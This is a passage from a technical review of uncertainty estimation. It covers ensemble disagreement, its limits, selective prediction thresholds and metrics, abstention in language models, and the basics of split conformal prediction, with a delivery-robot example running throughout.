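H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ [−Σ pₘ(y) ln p̄(y)]

We then replace ln p̄(y) with ln pₘ(y) − ln(pₘ(y)/p̄(y)). The first part gives the member's own entropy. The second gives KL(pₘ‖p̄) = Σ pₘ(y) ln(pₘ(y)/p̄(y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the member's prediction equals the average. The result is

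H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

or, in words, pooled entropy = mean member entropy + disagreement.

Researchers commonly use the mean member entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that the disagreement is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It measures how much less uncertain the prediction would be, on average, if we knew which member to use.

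Three two-member ensembles, each predicting whether the robot will cross a floor safely or slip, show what the split can detect.

| Members' probabilities (safe, slip) | Pooled entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| both (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| both (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two ensembles make the same pooled prediction, a 50% chance of a slip, but only the split shows that the first ensemble's members are individually confident and contradict each other. In the last row, the disagreement is zero whether the floor is dry or covered in ice, because the formula doesn't contain the true outcome.

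### Bias counted as noise

Jiménez and colleagues argue that ensembles leave shared errors out of their epistemic estimate and add them to the aleatoric one. Each network learns its variance from the distances between its predictions and the observed outcomes, so systematic errors in the predictions increase the variance. Suppose a floor has a true grip of 0.60, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02, but every member predicts 0.50. Each network then learns a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.10²), or about 0.10. The ensemble's noise estimate is about five times the true value, and its disagreement is zero.

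To show the effect, Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks failed to learn the rapid oscillations, so their predictions there were wrong. Yet the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty in that region was low, and its noise estimate was much higher than the actual noise in the data.

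*JUCAL* (2026) replies that this confusion comes from too restricted a class of models and vanishes when the class is expressive enough. That reply does not address the bias that Jiménez and colleagues say remains even in flexible classes.

Deep ensembles also miss part of the variation in what a network might have learned. Every member trains on the same data, so their disagreement reflects the random starting weights and data order, but not the variation that would come from drawing a different data set. Jiménez and colleagues measured both sources of variation by drawing 20 data sets from the same source and training 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks captured only the variation due to training. Ensembles that resample the data also underestimated the total in these experiments, although they should capture more of it than ordinary ensembles.

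### How training changes disagreement

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement depends on the training procedure rather than on what the learner doesn't know. Young gives one theorem for training objectives with a single best solution and another for cases where many solutions fit the data perfectly.

We can adapt the two-region world in the first theorem to the delivery robot. The robot collects all its data indoors, where it slips on half of its crossings. The path outside is heated at half of all buildings. The robot slips on 10% of crossings if the path is heated and on 90% if it isn't. The indoor data contains no information about the heating, so collecting more of it won't improve the robot's prediction for the path.

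If someone knew about the heating, their prediction for the next crossing would have an entropy of 0.325 nats, while the robot's has 0.693. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the robot's epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble could represent this correctly if half of its members predicted a 10% chance of a slip and the other half predicted 90%, as in the first row of the table. But if the members train on simulated crossings in many buildings, each gets the lowest average loss by predicting 50%, so training drives them all to that prediction. Their disagreement falls to zero, which wrongly implies that the robot's uncertainty is all due to chance.

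Young proves that disagreement always vanishes if one prediction is better than all others, the class contains it, and training reaches it. In an experiment with eight small networks and the same probabilities, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the correct value was 0.368 throughout.

Checking the predictions against average outcomes would not reveal the problem, because the robot does slip on half of its first outdoor crossings. Yet a single outdoor crossing would reduce its epistemic uncertainty from 0.368 to 0.146 nats. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. An agent needs to know which kind it has, because the second kind requires it to explore somewhere new.

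The second theorem concerns linear rules with more weights than observations. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights until they fit the data. It leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that the data don't constrain. The variance of the members' predictions for an input x is therefore

α²‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce.

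The path-finding example shows what this means. After the agent has observed the costs of the edges [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], and with starting weights centered on zero, the average member converges to the same weights as the ordinary regression. It therefore predicts that the untried edge [0, 0, 1] costs 1 instead of 0. The spread of the members around that wrong prediction depends on a setting that has nothing to do with edge costs:

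| Scale of the starting weights (α) | Standard deviation for [0, 0, 1] | Standard deviation for [0, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 0 |

With small starting weights, the ensemble's members nearly agree on the cost of an edge for which a KWIK learner would return ⊥. The table also shows that they agree on the cost of [0, 1, 1] for every α, because the observations determine it. In this linear setting, the ideal Bayesian variance is τ²‖Px‖², where τ is the prior standard deviation of the true weights. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times that, so it still ranks inputs correctly from most to least uncertain. The engineers would need other evidence, such as errors on held-out data, to decide how much disagreement is too much.

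Young notes that ordinary ensembles fall between the two cases, because engineers stop training early and tune the starting weights. The theorems therefore don't predict how much the members of a particular ensemble will disagree, but they show that the disagreement can be far too low or far too high while the underlying uncertainty stays the same.

### Less disagreement in larger models

Kirsch found a related problem by comparing averages of networks instead of single networks. He divided 24 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs into equal groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their average predictions became more alike. Disagreement between groups also became somewhat worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on.

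This happens because averaging cancels individual differences. The average of twelve independent predictions has only one-twelfth the variance of a single prediction. The 24 networks were as diverse as before, but most of their differences were now within the groups, so comparing the groups could not reveal them.

Kirsch suggests that wide networks, which have many units in each layer, may do something similar internally. He trained ten-member ensembles on handwritten digits and found that wider networks disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of its connections, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. The result fits his hypothesis, but he says other explanations are possible.

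Although the wider networks disagreed less, their disagreement became slightly better at separating clothing from digits, because that task depends on which inputs produce more disagreement, not on the absolute amount. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) gives a stronger example of collapse, in ensembles of networks that learn from linked data. Their members barely disagreed, even under a covariate shift that increased their errors.

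### The visible and invisible parts of the loss

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, accept that ensembles miss shared errors and try to measure how much they miss. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. That unavoidable loss is the floor, E. The average member's loss above it splits into two parts:

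average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first part, which the paper calls visible, is the error that pooling the members' predictions removes. The invisible part is the error that remains, including the errors that all members share.

The paper mainly pools predictions by averaging the log probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one. The visible part for each input then depends only on the members' predictions, so we can compute it without the correct answer. For two members, it is −ln Σ √(p₁(y)p₂(y)). It is close to the disagreement in the entropy split when the predictions are similar, but for the first ensemble in the earlier table it is 0.511 nats instead of 0.368.

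We can now add the true probabilities to the same examples.

| Members' probabilities (safe, slip) | True probabilities | Average loss above the floor | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.879 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| both (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| both (0.99, 0.01) | (0, 1) | 4.605 | 0 | 4.605 |

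Because the invisible part is never negative, the members' average loss above the floor on any input is at least as large as the visible part, which is their disagreement. This holds under any distribution shift and doesn't require realizability. But disagreement sets no upper limit on that loss, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee low loss.

The same reasoning clarifies the advice of Jiménez and colleagues to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. In the edge example, starting weights with α = 10 give the untried edge a variance of 50. That may be far more than an ideal Bayesian learner would report, but it is still a lower bound on the members' average squared error of 51. Large disagreement always means the members are making large errors on average, but bad training may be the cause.

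### How disagreement changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 groups of publicly available language models and in small models that they trained themselves. In each family, disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

A model with ten times as many parameters has 17% to 37% less disagreement. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had already found similar predictable trends in ensembles and Bayesian methods in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such trends describe only the visible part of the uncertainty.

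Their fits suggest that, as models get larger, the loss that doesn't show up as disagreement shrinks faster than the loss that does. In Delphi, one of the public model families, a tenfold increase in size reduces the loss that shows up as disagreement by 37% and the rest of the loss above the floor by 53%. An ensemble of larger models therefore disagrees less, but its disagreement makes up a larger share of the loss above the floor.

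That share is still small, about 9% for Delphi models with a billion parameters. In the paper's figures, their average loss is about 0.27 nats per byte of text above the estimated floor, and about 0.025 nats of that is visible. If both trends continued, the share would rise to only about 16% for models 100 times larger.

These shares depend on the floor, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte by extending the trend in the models' losses, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. Across that range, the share for the billion-parameter Delphi models varies from about 8% to 10%. The share's growth rate is also uncertain and is small under some estimates. The fall in disagreement does not depend on the floor.

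Another account, in which all the loss above the floor follows a power law and not just its invisible part, fits the data about equally well. Extended far enough, it would put the visible share above 100%, which is impossible. Testing larger ensembles is the only way to tell which account is closer to the truth.

As a further check, the researchers replaced the unknown true probabilities with the predictions of a stronger reference model. The visible share again grew overall with size in all five families. But a reference model can have the same blind spots as the models it is used to judge, and the share varied with the choice of reference.

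### Cheaper ensembles

Training several large language models separately takes a lot of computing. Most ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested predicted ordinary text less accurately than a single larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same amount of computing. One way to reduce the computing is late branching, which trains one model part of the way, copies it, and continues training each copy on the remaining data in a different order.

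Late branching removes much of the disagreement. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the fitted share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, is

0.857 × s^0.445

For copies that separate halfway through training, the formula predicts a loss of about 63%. The experiments did not test that exact point, but they branched at four others. After 62.5% of training, the loss was 62% to 75% on held-out web text. After 12.5%, it was already 28% to 34%, so even a short shared beginning can matter.

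LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a trained model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights for the task, so LoRA models built from the same original share most of their weights. Starting from the model that had completed 62.5% of its training, pairs of LoRA models disagreed two to four times less than pairs whose weights could all change. Agreement among several adapted copies of one language model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

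Another shortcut is to reward the members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one branch with such a reward, again after 62.5% of the shared training. The table gives their results for one model size, in bits per byte.

| Pair of models | Average member loss | Disagreement | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| late branching | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| late branching with a reward for disagreement | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
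| independent training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward nearly tripled the disagreement, but the members' predictions got worse, which offset 95% of the increase, so the ensemble barely improved. Independent training produced even more disagreement without making the members worse, and the ensemble was clearly better. Across all four sizes, the reward increased disagreement by a factor of 2.30 to 2.72, and the members' worse predictions offset 93% to 106% of the increase.

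This agrees with earlier work on image classifiers. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging disagreement during training helped small networks but harmed large ones. Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. If two members both give the right answer a probability close to 1, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less accurate. An agent that treats disagreement as a warning would then get false alarms caused by the training.

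### Where the findings conflict

Kirsch, like Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, finds that larger models disagree less. Kirsch compares their disagreement with that of smaller models and warns that it may understate what large models don't know. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare it with the remaining error, which falls faster, and conclude that ensembles become more useful as models get larger. Both conclusions can be right. If engineers choose a disagreement threshold for a small model and keep it for a larger one, the agent will abstain less often. Some of that change is appropriate because the larger model makes fewer errors, but the engineers can't tell how much without testing the threshold again.

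The dispute with Young is partly about what counts as ignorance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define the floor as the loss of the best possible prediction from the information in the input. If the robot's indoor data contain no information about the heating, the best possible prediction is a 50% chance of a slip, so its loss above the floor is zero. Young counts 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty here, because one fact about the building would improve the prediction. Young's definition is more useful to an agent that can go outside to find that fact.

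Real models may not behave as the collapse theorem describes. In the small language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement changed little once training exceeded 25 bytes of text per parameter. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the class contains the best predictor and that training finds it. But it suggests that models of a fixed size can keep disagreeing long after early training, so the theorem is a poor guide to how quickly their disagreement will disappear.

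An agent needs to know which inputs to distrust, and a visible share that grows on average doesn't guarantee that disagreement will expose the error on a particular input. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, among larger public models, disagreement predicted the estimated loss above the floor in individual contexts better than a single model's entropy did. But *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, in one family of world models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in situations typical of the task and only 0.027 in randomly generated ones.

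## How does selective prediction decide when to abstain?

Selective prediction abstains when a model's confidence score falls below a threshold. Ensemble disagreement can rank inputs from least to most doubtful, but it doesn't set that threshold. Engineers can derive it from how harmful errors and abstentions are, or choose it on labeled data so that the error rate stays below a limit.

### Chow's rule

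Suppose an error costs 1, an abstention costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs c. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, so the agent should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) credits Chow (1970) with formalizing this trade-off. The rule picks the action with the lower expected loss for each input, so no other abstention rule has a lower average loss.

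If a slip is as bad as 100 stops, c is 0.01, and the delivery robot should drive only when it has at least a 99% chance of being right. If a slip is only as bad as two stops, c is 0.5, and a 50% chance is enough. The signal in the earlier example flagged 100 predictions, of which 60 were right. That 60% is above the second threshold but far below the first, so stopping on the flagged predictions did harm when c was 0.5 and helped when c was 0.01.

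The rule requires the true probability p, but a model gives only an estimate of it. The robot's threshold of 0.90 follows from treating a slip as ten times as bad as a stop. On the ice, its confidence was 0.97, so it followed the rule correctly by not stopping, but that estimate was wrong.

### The risk-coverage curve

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a model f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. In this notation,

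acceptance rate = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(x) is wrong and g(x) = 1) / P(g(x) = 1)

Each confidence threshold gives one acceptance rate and one selective risk, and plotting the second against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. ("Coverage" is this literature's word for the acceptance rate.)

Suppose the robot makes ten predictions about whether it can cross a floor safely. The table lists them from most to least confident, and each row shows what happens if the robot accepts that prediction and all those above it. The last column adds up the errors and the stops, with c = 0.1.

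| Confidence | Prediction | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.7 |
| 0.96 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | right | 50% | 20.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.93 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 2.1 |
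| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 3.0 |

Confidence scores affect the curve only through how they rank the predictions. If the robot squared every score, 0.90 would become 0.81, but the same seven predictions would still come first and the selective risks would not change. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore argue that a network's output scores can be useful for abstention even if they are poor estimates of probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they accepted the 60% of images with the largest top class scores, and the error rate on those images was 10%. When they instead used a score based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network, the error rate was more than 20% at the same acceptance rate.

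Chow's threshold, by contrast, depends on the actual values of the confidence scores, so it works only if they are calibrated. This means that 90% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value. The robot's scores average 0.88, but only 70% of its predictions are right. With c = 0.1, Chow's rule accepts the first seven predictions, for a total loss of 1.3. Stopping every time would give a loss of 1.0, and accepting only the first three predictions would give 0.7. The engineers could find a better threshold from labeled outcomes, though they would need far more than ten.

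Raising the threshold does not always reduce the error rate. In the table, raising the robot's threshold from 0.90 to 0.96 increases the selective risk from 14.3% to 25%, because the robot discards three correct predictions and keeps four, one of which is wrong. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of thresholds, the predictions between them are no more accurate on average than those above the higher one. The proof uses the fact that accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups, so discarding the more accurate group lowers it.

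### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The harm an error causes is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that must decide when to hand control back to its driver. In their method, engineers instead set a maximum for the selective risk, which is the error rate on the inputs the model accepts. They also supply a trained classifier, a confidence score and m labeled examples. The method looks for a confidence threshold that accepts as many inputs as possible while keeping the selective risk below the maximum, except with a small probability δ.

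For one threshold fixed in advance, the guarantee comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose n labeled examples pass the threshold and k of them are errors. The upper bound b on the selective risk is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be exactly δ. When there are no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − b)ⁿ = δ and

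b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 300 accepted examples, no errors and δ = 0.05, b is 0.99%, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted inputs is below about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to 1.57%.

This calculation is valid for only one threshold. If engineers try many and keep the one with the best result, they are likely to pick one that looked good by luck. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds so that the probability that at least one bound fails is still at most δ.

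| Thresholds tried | δ for each | Bound from 300 acceptances without an error | Acceptances without an error needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.75% | 528 |
| 315 | 0.00016 | 2.87% | 871 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.25% | 986 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by using binary search. They sort the examples by confidence and test a threshold in the middle. If its bound is below the target, they try a lower threshold; otherwise they try a higher one. For m examples, this takes about log₂ m tests, or 10 for 1,000 examples, and they divide δ by that number. However, their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses later thresholds using the results of earlier tests on the same labels. A stricter method fixes all the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels and corrects for all of them.

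On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified about 6.5% of the images. With a target error rate of 1%, the search accepted 78.6% of new images, of which 0.92% were misclassified. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, it accepted only 21% with a target of 2%. All these results used δ = 0.001.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used the stricter method with 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labeled images. The classifier was wrong on 7.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. With 1,000 labeled images and a target of 5%, a score based on the entropy of the network's output accepted 84.8% of test images, of which 2.05% were errors. Adding a measure of how far each image lay from typical members of its predicted class reduced the acceptance rate to 80.6%. With only 250 labeled images, this combined score could not meet the target, which is unsurprising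 because a 5% bound then requires at least 171 acceptances even if none is an error. The study covers one network on one data set, so it is weak evidence against distance scores in general, but it shows how much a guarantee depends on the number of labeled images.

These guarantees don't require calibrated confidence scores, but a poor score makes the system abstain more or leaves it with no threshold that meets the target. The guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labeled examples, so they no longer hold under distribution shift. They also limit only the average error rate over all accepted inputs, and the rate for some kinds of input can be much higher.

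### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want a single number instead of a whole curve. The most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. Jaeger and colleagues recommended this measure.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger and Lüth, argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Selective risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted inputs, so a single error on the most confident input gives a risk of 100% when one input is accepted, 50% when two are and 33% when three are. Their proposed replacement, AUGRC, divides by the total number of inputs instead, so it measures the average share of inputs that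 end up as undetected errors.

We can compare the two measures on the robot's ten predictions and on two variations of them. In the first variation, the confident error moves from fourth place to first. In the second, a worse classifier makes four errors, and its confidence ranks them no better than chance.

| Positions of the errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 10 | 0.153 | 0.11 |
| 1, 8 and 10 | 0.337 | 0.14 |
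| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 0.307 | 0.22 |

Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. Moving one error up three places in the ranking more than doubles AURC, so the worse classifier ends up with the lower AURC, although the better classifier still has the lower AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on the CIFAR-10 test images. One method made fewer errors than another and ranked them better, but had a worse AURC because of a few confident errors out of 446. Many of the images that produced such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the data. Across six data sets and 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets.

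There is a case for caring about confident errors, because an agent that acts only on its most confident predictions will encounter few others. An average over all thresholds doesn't describe that agent's situation well. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk at a fixed threshold as the right measure for a system in use, and suggest limiting AUGRC to the relevant range when some acceptance rates would never occur.

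### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstention can also lower the average error rate while doing little good, or even harm, for a particular group of inputs. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five data sets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each, an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer, and models learn to rely on it. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may rely on the tube to detect the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

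Abstention improved average accuracy on all five data sets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only the most confident half of the predictions raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. But accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identifies hair color, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

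Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when a prediction is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold τ, the model abstains on every prediction whose margin is between −τ and τ. They prove that abstention raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below, provided the margins have a symmetric distribution from a broad family that includes the normal distribution.

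Suppose 90% of the robot's floors are indoors, where its margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1, and 10% are outdoors, where the mean is −0.25. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, and the threshold is 1.

| Floors | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Outdoors | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All | 80% | 91% | 50% |

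Outdoors, the robot is wrong on two-thirds of the floors it decides to cross, but if the engineers looked only at the last row, they would conclude that abstention was working well.

One remedy is to make the model perform more equally across groups before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimize the loss in whichever group had the highest loss. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on two data sets. This training requires someone to identify the groups and label their members in advance. It is also unclear how common the problem is, because the researchers chose data sets on which models were already known to rely on misleading features.

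### Why language models guess

Whether a language model learns to abstain depends partly on how its developers score it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

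They propose to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only if p > t. This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c, rescaled so that a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess the other 40 with a 10% chance of being right.

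| Scoring | Deduction for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −44 | 60 |

(The paper lists a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests rather than adding new ones for false statements, because developers would still optimize for the many tests that reward guessing. They also propose stating the confidence target in the question, so that one model can adapt to different penalties for wrong answers. If the target is unstated, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does may each be best under a different penalty.

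The argument shows that guessing maximizes the usual score, but it doesn't measure how many false statements the scoring causes. The same paper traces many of them to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Better scoring would stop rewarding guesses, but the model would still need a way to detect which questions it can't answer reliably.

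### Results from 2026

One way is to train the model to flag questions it is likely to get wrong. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) did this with a small, three-billion-parameter language model. The researchers asked it each training question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they added an "I don't know" marker to the correct answer before training the model on it. The trained model still gives an answer when it adds the marker, so we can check whether that answer is wrong. The paper's published rates imply the following results on new questions from the same three question collections.

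| Collection | All answers that are wrong | Marked answers that are wrong | Answers without the marker | Error rate without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 70% | 92% | 57% | 54% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82% | 91% | 55% | 73% |
| SciQ (science) | 37% | 78% | 89% | 33% |

The marker is usually justified when it appears, and the training lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with ordinary training. But answers without the marker are still wrong about half the time on HaluEval and nearly three-quarters of the time on MedQA, so a missing marker is a poor sign that the model knows the answer.

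Larger models give better results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, estimate confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks. Their method, XConf, works in three steps:

1. The model completes a task and states its confidence.
2. The method finds the 50 most similar past episodes, in which the model faced a similar task with similar confidence, and calculates how often it succeeded.
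3. The model reviews those episodes and states a new confidence, which the method averages with the success rate.

They tested it with four models on nine benchmarks that covered reasoning, programming, questions about images, and agent tasks. Discarding the least confident 10% of episodes raised accuracy among the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average, and accuracy improved in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Average accuracy without abstention was about 67%, so discarding the same number of episodes but only failures would have raised it by 7.4 points. The 4.8-point gain implies that about 23% of the discarded episodes were successes.

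The largest gain was 8.7 points, from 80.5% to 89.2%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents. The maximum possible gain from any ranking there was 8.9 points, so nearly all the discarded episodes must have been failures.

Simpler methods provide part of the benefit. On the reasoning benchmarks, the least confident fifth of episodes contained 50% of all errors under XConf and 45% when the model stated its own confidence. XConf also depends on a reliable record of outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true outcomes with the model's own judgments of its success, the results were worse than with no recorded outcomes at all, because the model misjudged the episodes in which it was confidently wrong. Using judgments from a separate language model, which agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit.

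Where nobody can supply outcomes, a model's agreement with itself is a possible substitute. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ask a model each calibration question twice and record whether the two answers match. One match says little about one question, but over many questions the matches show how often the model repeats an answer given with a certain confidence score. The method then adjusts the score to equal that frequency. At any adjusted score C,

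|accuracy − C| ≤ |repeat rate − C| + |accuracy − repeat rate|

where both rates are averages over the answers with that score. With enough questions, the method guarantees that the first term on the right is small on average. The second term can't be measured without correct answers. If a model repeats its answers 90% of the time on some group of questions but is right on only 40% of them, the method will report a confidence of about 0.9.

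## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and what remains when the data change?

Conformal prediction guarantees a minimum coverage, which is the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and does not require realizability. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which data points arrive carries no information.

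### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labeled data out of training as a calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe these steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger when the outcome y fits the model's prediction for x less well.
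2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true outcome.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the acceptable miss rate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers have 99 calibration floors and choose α = 0.1. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If the score is the distance between the predicted and true grip, this threshold is the interval's margin, which was 0.08 in the earlier example.

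When the number in step 3 is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. A useful set therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001.

For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the true class. The set then contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

### Why the guarantee holds

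The proof adds the new floor's score, computed with its true grip, to the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 floors are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

The interval contains the true grip exactly when the new score's rank among all 100 scores is 90 or lower, because at most 89 calibration scores are then below it and it falls below the 90th smallest of them. Coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

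That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new floors. The engineers have only one calibration set, and their coverage with it may be higher or lower than 90%. If the floors are independent draws, this coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and 0.9 points with 999. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that split conformal prediction controls this variation without modification.

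A poor model makes the prediction sets less useful but doesn't reduce their coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a score that is random noise. The set is then a random selection of outcomes, large enough to contain the true one at the guaranteed rate.

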